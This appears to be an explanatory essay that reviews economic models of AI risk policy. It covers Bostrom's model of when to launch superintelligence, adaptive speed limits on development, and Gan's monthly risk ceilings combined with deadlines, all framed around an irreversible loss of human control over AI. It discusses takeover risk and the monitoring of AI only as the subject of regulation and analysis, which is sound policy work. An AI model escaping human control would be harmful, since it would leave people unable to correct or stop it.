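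Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite polls, expert warnings and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is good evidence of growing concern, but people may have become more worried because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a government facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest, as Roussel and colleagues point out.

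## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch

The main argument against a long halt is that people go on dying while it lasts. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom uses expected value to work out how long those people should be willing to wait. He thinks their situation is like that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon. He rejects the more common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

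### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares the two options in Table A, launching immediately and never launching. The 40 years of remaining life are roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone at that level, the average remaining life would be about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *p* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

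(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

When a reader on the online forum LessWrong took Bostrom to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, he replied that this description could be highly misleading, because the result shows only that life expectancy would rise. The calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40 and, like Table A, leaves out future generations and the option of waiting. He also says in the paper that even its more elaborate models don't support any particular policy on their own.

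### Waiting for safety research

The next model adds the option to wait. Each year before the launch, people have a 2.5% chance of dying (*m*₀ = 1/40). After a successful launch, this falls to about 0.07% (*m*₁ = 1/1,400). Safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from its starting value *p*₀ at a steady rate *r*. If we launch after *t* years, the average person's expected remaining life is

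(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if we launch as soon as the remaining risk is no more than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is an exit threshold, and it is about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. About four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

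The next table gives the thresholds and a selection of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
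| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waits are short both when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In this version, never launching is best only if the risk exceeds 97% and research makes no progress.

The model overestimates deaths from a short delay. A 2.5% yearly death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't imply that one person in forty dies each year, since most people die when they are old. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.8% would lower the threshold from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would then be around a decade instead of eight months.

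### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what people value. He first applies a discount rate of 3%, so that each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it. Next, he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life today. Finally, he adds a mild aversion to risk, under which doubling someone's discounted years makes their life only 1.67 times as valuable. A person this averse to risk would need at least a 60% chance of winning to accept a gamble between that doubling and immediate death.

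| Risk falls by 10% a year | Starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion as well | Now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters much more when research is slow. With no progress, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, so someone facing a 50% risk should never launch. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years, which for practically everyone alive today amounts to never launching.

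Making life after the launch more attractive has a limited effect on when to launch. With a 3% discount rate and research that cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by 10% a year, waiting is better in the model if the risk is above 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good. This is because a better future makes it more important to survive until the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds.

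Even with risk aversion, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model can come while the risk is still high. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time is when it is still 21%.

### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built the AI system, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems. In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the next five years and 2% after that.

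| Risk if launched today | Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.5 months | 2.5% |
| 20% | 12% | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.3 years | 15% |
| 80% | 47% | 3.0 years | 21% |
| 99% | 58% | 4.9 years | 21% |

No pause in the eight scenarios lasts longer than 6.3 years. If developers could build the system sooner, the best policy in Bostrom's model would often be to do so and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario above, with a 20% risk today, they would build it immediately and launch after 1.3 years, which is 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

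These results depend heavily on the assumed schedule. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes research slows down. He offers plausible reasons for the early burst of progress but no measurements of it. A system that was ready to launch might also be harder to study safely than its predecessors, or its owners might be unwilling to leave it idle.

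### Letting test results decide

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption, made in the models so far, that everyone knows the starting risk. When the system first exists, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. He gives each level the same probability (a uniform prior), so the average risk is 50%.

Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

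Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from a final date, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting for more test results. If the system already exists and research follows one of his slower schedules, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1% and 8.9 years when it is 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Under a slightly faster schedule, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected value rises by about 3% in both cases.

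### Replacing the prior with a range

The average risk under a uniform prior depends on which risk levels Bostrom lists. If he had left out 95% and 99%, the average would have been 31%. Under deep uncertainty, we have only a range of possible risk levels, without probabilities for the levels within it.

In the basic timing model, the uniform prior gives the same result as a known risk of 50%, so the optimal wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. The next table applies two rules that use only the lowest and highest risks in the range.

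| Range for the starting risk | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 8.1 months | About 9 days |
| 1% to 50% | 9.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% to 99% | 15.9 years | 6.3 years |

The waiting ends under both rules. It would end after about 16 years even if the upper end started at 100%. In the earlier examples, no favorable test result could lower an upper end of 100%. Here it falls because safety work makes the system itself less dangerous, and the model assumes that everybody knows how fast this happens.

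The result changes if the speed of research is uncertain too. Suppose the starting risk is between 5% and 80%, and research might cut it by anything from 0% to 50% a year. For maxmin expected utility, the least favorable case is an 80% risk that never falls. Waiting would then let people die without reducing the risk, so the rule recommends launching immediately, even though it is meant to be cautious. If the starting risk could be as high as 99%, it would recommend never launching. Bostrom's finding that most delays should be modest therefore doesn't hold under deep uncertainty about research. If we can justify a minimum rate of progress, any delay the rule recommends is finite. At a minimum of 1% a year, for example, it recommends launching after 14.3 years if the upper end of the starting risk is 80%.

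Test results can also affect the decision only if the set of possible priors is limited. If the set includes a prior that assigns 100% probability to a starting risk of 99%, that prior stays in the set after any number of passes. On the slower schedule, someone using maxmin expected utility would then launch after 6.3 years whatever the tests showed, with a worst-case risk of 40%. If every prior must assign at least 5% probability to each of the seven risk levels, the 99% level can have at most 70%. A single pass lowers that maximum to 42%, so the tests can affect the decision again.

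### Whose lives count, and how

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly to the exclusion of future generations. Bostrom says he is examining only one moral perspective, but Haggstrom regards this statement as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that he doesn't think this perspective is correct on its own, but that it should have some weight in a "moral parliament", where several moral views influence the decision. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

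The critic is right about the difference, and even modest concern for the future changes the results. Another reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%, and those people would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

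We can also add future generations to the formula directly. Suppose their existence is worth 14,000 years for each person now alive, ten times what that person could gain. The best wait in the same example is then about 28 years, and the risk at launch is 1.1%. Making their existence worth ten times more adds roughly another 28 years. Counting future generations can therefore justify a much longer wait, but the wait stays finite as long as research keeps reducing the risk.

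Haggstrom also objects to measuring people's interests by the length and quality of their lives. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone launches, and finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom's general answer on LessWrong was that we can analyze the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, much as a doctor can explain an operation before the patient decides. That answers the charge that his method overrides people's wishes, but good advice isn't enough to justify a launch, because one person can't consent for everyone else.

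Bostrom thinks people's concern for their children and their love for their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, roughly cancel out. He also points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch.

### Are the gains too optimistic?

Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. He considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the model assumes that a successful launch gives these gains to everybody, and readers doubted that poor people would get the treatments. If only 10% of people got them, the limit in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 77%, and if only 1% did, to 25%.

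Other readers pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the system. The models leave these outcomes out, so they may make launching look better than it is. They may also make it look worse, because, as Bostrom notes, a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would lengthen the best pause in Bostrom's model. In the slower schedule, with a 50% starting risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine cuts death rates as much as he expects superintelligence to, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but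 says progress has been slow so far.

### How a pause can backfire

The models treat the launch date as something we can simply choose. In reality, Bostrom warns, an attempt to delay the launch could do more harm than good. His examples include:

- A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Companies spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers.
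- Work moves to secret projects, less careful countries or the military.
- Countries accuse each other of cheating, and the dispute leads to conflict.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- The power needed to enforce a pause pushes the world toward totalitarianism.
- A brief pause hardens into a permanent ban.

Bostrom calls these failures plausible but gives no probabilities for them. Critics replied that several are failures of badly designed pauses. A halt that also covered chips and algorithms, for example, would not leave a stock of improvements waiting to be used. Bostrom accepts that a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

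Rerunning the basic model each year does not lead to endless delay, as one reader worried it might. The model recommends launching once the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of research brings the risk closer to that level. If it first recommends waiting three years, then running it again a year later for the people then alive gives two more years rather than another three.

Real people are less consistent than those in the model. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if nobody procrastinates, each new group of people in charge may be healthy and not very old, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if one actor dominated or an international body had wide discretion over the launch date. The draft treaty's Executive Council would be such a body.

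A pause by a single leading company is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his models recommend. A government could instead permit a launch once the system met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than a ban, but doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough. His formula gives a precise standard, but officials could apply it only if they could measure the remaining risk.

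## Speed limits that adapt to what is learned

Bostrom's formula picks a date for launching one finished system. A regulator could instead let a company make its technology more powerful in steps, and decide after each step how far it may go next. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, work out the best way to do this when the regulator can't tell what the company has learned. They judge each policy by its worst case, yet the best one still lets the technology advance.

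### The firm, the regulator and the cap

In each period, a firm chooses the level of a technology, meaning how far to develop or deploy it. The firm can raise the level but never lower it. The technology is either good or harmful, and higher levels bring society larger gains if it is good and larger losses if it is harmful. The firm and the regulator initially assign the same probability to the technology being harmful.

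They learn about the technology both by raising the level and by waiting, since evidence also arrives while the level stays the same. Raising the level risks locking in something dangerous, while waiting delays the gains. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and may see more.

The firm also cares less about harm than society does. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function and *g*(0) = 0. This covers a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm, or one that captures an outsized share of the gains.

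An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level in each period. The firm chooses freely below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator updates the cap based on public evidence but never lowers it. It finds the right caps by working out what levels it would choose if it ran the technology itself using only public information.

### A two-year example

Let the technology have a 20% probability of being harmful and the following yearly payoffs for society.

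| Level | If good | If harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no use | 0 | 0 |
| 1: pilot | 1 | −1 |
| 2: full use | 10 | −60 |

Running the pilot produces a public test result that identifies half of harmful technologies. A separate study, published at the start of the second year whatever the firm does, identifies 80% of them. Neither flags a good technology as harmful, and their errors are independent. We ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

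A clean pilot test lowers the probability of harm to 11%. Full use for the rest of the first year would then be worth 2.2, and staying at the pilot level 0.8. A regulator that looked only one year ahead would therefore permit full use, but nobody could reverse that decision if the study later found harm. Over both years, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never use the technology | 0 |
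| Full use in year 1 if the pilot test is clean | 3.8 |
| Nothing in year 1, then pilot and full use in year 2 while results are clean | 6.8 |
| Pilot in year 1, then full use in year 2 if both results are clean | 7.2 |

The regulator should therefore cap the level at 1 in the first year and raise the cap to 2 in the second if both results are clean. A harmful technology still has a one-in-ten chance of passing both checks, so the overall probability that full use turns out harmful is 2%.

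### The best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem says that no policy guarantees society more than this cap does. They compare it with every system of taxes, subsidies and prohibitions that depends on the firm's past levels and the public evidence. In symbols, with ℓ*ₜ* for the level in period *t* and β for the discount factor,

max over policies, min over firms, of E[Σ β^(*t*−1) *v*(ℓ*ₜ*)] = max over public plans of E[Σ β^(*t*−1) *v*(ℓ*ₜ*)]

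and the cap achieves this value. "Firms" here means every combination of private learning and preferences that the model allows, and "public plans" means those the regulator could carry out itself.

Half of the proof considers a firm that knows only what is public. Under any policy, such a firm can only follow a plan that the regulator could have chosen. In the example, none of those plans is worth more than 7.2, so no policy can guarantee more than that, and many guarantee less. With no cap, for instance, a firm that bore a tenth of the harm would go to full use as soon as the pilot test was clean, leaving society with 3.8.

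The harder half shows that private information can't push the result below 7.2 while the cap is in force. A firm that always goes up to the cap gives society the planned result, so only firms that go slower could lower it. Suppose a private warning raises a firm's probability of harm to 90%, and the firm expects to learn the truth next year. If it bears a tenth of the harm, a pilot this year is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01 to it. But it can't withdraw, so it would lose another 0.1 next year if the pilot were harmful. That lowers the value of starting to −0.08, so the firm waits for the option value. Society, which bears all the harm, gains 1.7 from the same delay.

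Koh and Sanguanmoo prove the general version by working backwards from the last period. Society's expected gain from the firm's delay is at least the firm's expected gain divided by the slope of *g* just above zero. That slope is 1 in this example. A firm slows down voluntarily only if it expects to gain, so society can expect to gain too. For instance, if the firm learned the truth before starting, society would get 8.8.

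This assumes that firms never worry more about harm than society does. A firm that feared lawsuits might abandon a technology society wanted, and a cap would not encourage the firm to continue. The cap also slows firms that have evidence the technology is good. Even a firm that knew this for certain would have to spend the first year at the pilot level, and society would lose 9. The regulator accepts this loss because a reckless firm could claim the same certainty. If the regulator knew how likely each kind of firm was, another policy might do better on average.

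### A policy the regulator would keep

A firm that expects the regulator to revise its policy can change its behavior to influence the revision. The second theorem is that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against every learning process and preference.

Let *S*(φ, *F*, *u*) be society's expected payoff from now on under policy φ, when the firm learns by process *F* and has preferences *u*. A policy φ is time-consistent if, at every point, no replacement φ′ satisfies

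*S*(φ′, *F*, *u*) ≥ *S*(φ, *F*, *u*) for every *F* and *u*, with > for at least one

The requirement covers points that the firm could reach only by breaking an earlier cap. Uniqueness ignores payments that change nobody's choices.

Other policies can match the guarantee. The regulator could keep the same caps and also pay the firm a bonus of 0.1 for running the first-year pilot. Society would still get at least 7.2, but the worried firm would now start the pilot, since the bonus exceeds the 0.08 it would otherwise lose. A regulator that reconsidered this policy would cancel the bonus, because cancelling it improves the outcome with some firms and never worsens it. The proof removes inducements like this from the last period back to the first, until only the cap remains.

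This is a modest form of consistency, because a replacement must do at least as well against every possible firm. A regulator that became confident about what kind of firm it faced might still want to change the cap. The problem in the earlier probe example doesn't arise here, because the regulator starts with one probability of harm instead of a range.

### The starting probability still matters

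The regulator in this model plans for the worst case over what the firm learns and what it wants, but still needs an ordinary probability that the technology is harmful. Changing that probability in the example changes the cap.

| Starting probability of harm | Cap in year 1 | Cap in year 2 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use if the pilot test is clean | No change | 11.9 |
| 20% | Pilot | Full use if both results are clean | 7.2 |
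| 50% | No use | Full use if both results are clean | 2.0 |
| 70% | No use | Pilot if the study is clean | 0.2 |
| 90% | No use | No use | 0 |

The answers in the 2023 survey span most of this table, so the researchers who gave them could accept both theorems and still disagree about whether to allow the technology at all. The regulator also needs to know how often the test and the study miss a harmful technology.

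A regulator that knows only a range of probabilities could combine the cap with maxmin expected utility. For a range of 5% to 50%, it would use the caps in the 50% row, because none of these plans does better when harm is more likely. If the range reached 100%, the cap would stay at zero forever, as in the earlier examples of updating.

### Learning by waiting

Earlier economic models allowed only one way of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns by waiting. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The chance of a disaster in any given year doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe, whatever the level of adoption. If a dangerous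 technology causes a disaster at a rate of λ per year, the odds that the technology is dangerous after *t* years without a disaster are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λ*t*).

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a new technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and usually speeding up later. In their worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time the probability of danger has fallen to about 3%. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

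The better technology gets a slower timetable for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay takes little away from their total value. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A regulator that couldn't set such taxes could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

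The central assumption fits slow, recognizable misuse better than loss of control, because we would learn little from forty years without a disaster about a superintelligence that nobody had launched.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms show up only when people use the technology. In each of two periods, full adoption yields a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first.

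If people can stop using the technology, full adoption at once is worthwhile when the probability of harm is no more than

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the calculation leading up to it gives a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 17%, compared with 10% without any learning. Someone who puts the probability at 15% therefore adopts despite expecting to lose 0.5 in the first period, because they can stop if they find harm and continue if they don't.

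With the same numbers, immediate full adoption makes sense only up to 5.5% if adoption is irreversible. At 10%, the best policy is to adopt in half of the economy and expand if nothing goes wrong. At 11%, adoption would lose money if nobody could learn from it, but a trial in 44% of the economy is still worthwhile. Gans concludes that learning by doing makes optimists more cautious about irreversible adoption and gives mild pessimists a reason to start.

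The two models differ on delay mainly because they differ on where evidence comes from. Gans is writing about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says worries about catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI. Even after an irreversible mistake, the people in his model survive into the second period and can limit further adoption.

### When the first dangerous step is the last

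If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it, so useful evidence has to come from safer levels of use or from waiting. In the two-year example, if the pilot revealed nothing about full use, the caps would stay the same because the study would still be informative, but the guaranteed value would fall from 7.2 to 6.0. If the study also revealed nothing, the 20% probability of harm would keep the cap at the pilot level in both years, which amounts to a ban on full use.

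A record of safe steps can also mislead. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, one of its ten steps is fatal, with each equally likely to be that step. The first step carries a 2% risk. After nine safe steps, the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen to 2.4%, so people are much more confident in it. But the tenth step now carries that entire 2.4% risk, slightly more than the first step did. If only the tenth step could be fatal, nine safe steps would leave the probability that the technology is harmful at 20%.

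Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a lot. That is reasonable evidence about the systems people have built, but weaker evidence about a system with abilities none of them had.

In an earlier model, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, *Robust Technology Regulation*) show how a firm could go wrong in this way. They describe "weak optimism", in which the absence of disaster keeps a firm just confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same beliefs, would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with the level of development, the resulting loss to society has no upper limit. A hard cap on development limits this loss, and the regulator can raise the cap as it learns, so robustness "does not require holding up technological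 progress in perpetuity".

Waiting can also make the dangerous step safer. In an extension of the 2026 model, a harmful technology may become good over time, for example because researchers find a remedy, but no faster at higher levels than at lower ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that both theorems still hold, with caps that allow for the chance of a remedy. The regulator must then estimate how quickly remedies arrive, which is as hard here as in Bostrom's model.

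AI companies have begun to propose limits that depend on evidence other than a lack of disasters. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a complete pause but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each company to adopt a series of limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a particular milestone.

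Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make a model considerably more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, by contrast, the regulator can observe the technology's level exactly. The companies would also set their own limits, whereas in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the regulator imposes a cap because the firm might otherwise go too fast.

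## Monthly risk ceilings combined with a deadline

A regulator could limit the risk of catastrophe instead of how advanced AI may become. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on that risk in any month and a deadline for each stage of AI development. Under the deadline, no stage may arrive more than a set number of months late, because a rival country could otherwise take the lead.

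Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how much safety researchers achieve in the extra time, which nobody knows. Gan therefore counts the promises as guaranteed only if they hold for every level of research productivity that the evidence doesn't rule out. Maxmin expected utility handles a range of probabilities in much the same way, by judging each option by its lowest expected utility across that range.

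### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan's model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe arrives, given that it hasn't happened yet:

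λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

- State hazard, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a system of capability *F* in operation for a month.
- Step hazard, *k*(*F*), is the danger of each further unit of progress. We multiply it by *F*′, the monthly rate of progress.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both hazards, for the current system and all later ones.

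Suppose a company takes twice as long to get from one level of capability to the next and learns nothing about safety on the way. The total step hazard stays the same because the company makes the same progress, but the total state hazard doubles because its systems operate for twice as long. In this model, slowing down steadily is dangerous unless researchers use the time to learn.

They learn at the rate

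*S*′ = *a* × σ × *y*(*s*)

where *s* is the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5%, *y* is 1. At 100%, it is only 2.74, because extra computing power has diminishing returns. In Gan's main example σ is 0.086, which means that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The unknown productivity is *a*, and *a* = 1 is the value that Gan fits to other people's forecasts.

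If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.

### The minimum productivity

In the example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline allows 12 months of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The central calculation is then short:

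1. Dividing 2.82 by 0.0492 gives about 57, so researchers have to learn enough to make the final system 57 times less dangerous.
2. A 57-fold cut takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research and *a* = 1, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole cut takes about 17.2 months.
4. Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.
5. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

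In general, with *c* for the ceiling, *T* for the full-speed time and *L* for the permitted delay, both promises require

*a* ≥ ln(*h*(1)/*c*) / (σ × 2.74 × (*T* + *L*))

No policy can do better than this, because the calculation assumes that every chip is used for safety work for all 30 months. That would leave no chips to build the AI system, so a real policy needs somewhat higher productivity.

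| Productivity, *a* | Shortest time in which the final system could meet the ceiling | Could both promises hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.1 | 14 years | No |
| 0 | Never | No |

If productivity is zero, *S* stays at zero and the final system remains 57 times too dangerous, however long the company waits. Under the ceiling alone, the company would have to stop short of that system forever. The deadline rules this out, so no policy satisfies both promises.

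Ruling out zero productivity isn't enough, because whatever the deadline, some positive values are too low to meet it. To promise both a monthly risk ceiling and a deadline, a regulator has to justify a positive minimum for productivity. Bostrom's timing model similarly needs a minimum rate of safety progress to guarantee that the wait ends.

The regulator could also relax one of its promises. Doubling the ceiling lowers the required productivity only from 0.57 to 0.47, because it removes just one halving. Allowing three years of delay instead of one lowers it to 0.32. Extending the delay therefore helps more, but a country acting alone may not have three years before a rival catches up.

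### Learning first, then developing

Gan constructs a policy that comes close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance its AI. It then follows the original full-speed schedule exactly a year late.

This second phase takes only a small share of the company's computing power, because that power doubles every six months in the model. At full speed, the company would have used half its computing power to make AI more capable. A year later it has four times as much, so the same work takes only an eighth, and the other seven eighths can go to safety research.

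At full pace, step hazard equals state hazard in the last stretch of development, so safety knowledge has to cut the total hazard by a factor of about 114. That requires *S* to reach 4.74. If productivity is 0.69, the first year contributes 1.96 and the next 18 months contribute 2.78, which is just enough. This policy therefore meets both the monthly risk ceiling and the deadline when productivity is at least 0.69. No policy can meet both when productivity is below 0.57, and Gan leaves open whether any policy can between 0.57 and 0.69.

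If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. At the higher, fitted productivity, it leaves 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Full speed would be even more dangerous at the lower productivity, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the policy's benefit.

Under the policy, customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The percentage is small only because services grow so quickly that the five-year total is almost 14 times the two-year total. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling whatever happens, though a company with no sales for two and a half years might struggle to buy the chips.

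Better evidence about productivity reduces the services customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its computing power during development. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services, but the risk of catastrophe at the fitted productivity would be 8% instead of 2%.

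All of this assumes that early research still protects later systems. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the final milestone, the policy requires a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value.

That possibility might favor Bostrom's advice to build the system first and pause afterward. Gan tests this with a different year-long pause, during which customers keep their usual service. If early knowledge fades by half and research also becomes three times as productive as AI improves, starting the pause in month 9 is best and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% if it starts immediately. If knowledge lasts, starting immediately is best and leaves a 15% risk.

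### Why the model needs a deadline

A short pause changes the cumulative hazard in two ways. It adds knowledge, which reduces all the hazard still ahead, and it keeps the current system in operation for longer. Per month of pause, the net saving is

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of the current system. At the start of the example, with the usual 5% share for safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. After month 15.9 it is negative, because the current system has become dangerous and little hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

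This formula shows when a company should start a pause but gives no reason to end one. As long as knowledge keeps its value, each month of pause shrinks *A* and *w* in the same proportion, so if the first month was worth taking, the next is too, though its benefit is smaller. A company that cared only about preventing catastrophe would resume only because of the deadline. In Bostrom's model, the reason to resume is that people die during the wait. Gan reports the lost services separately and doesn't weigh them against the risk.

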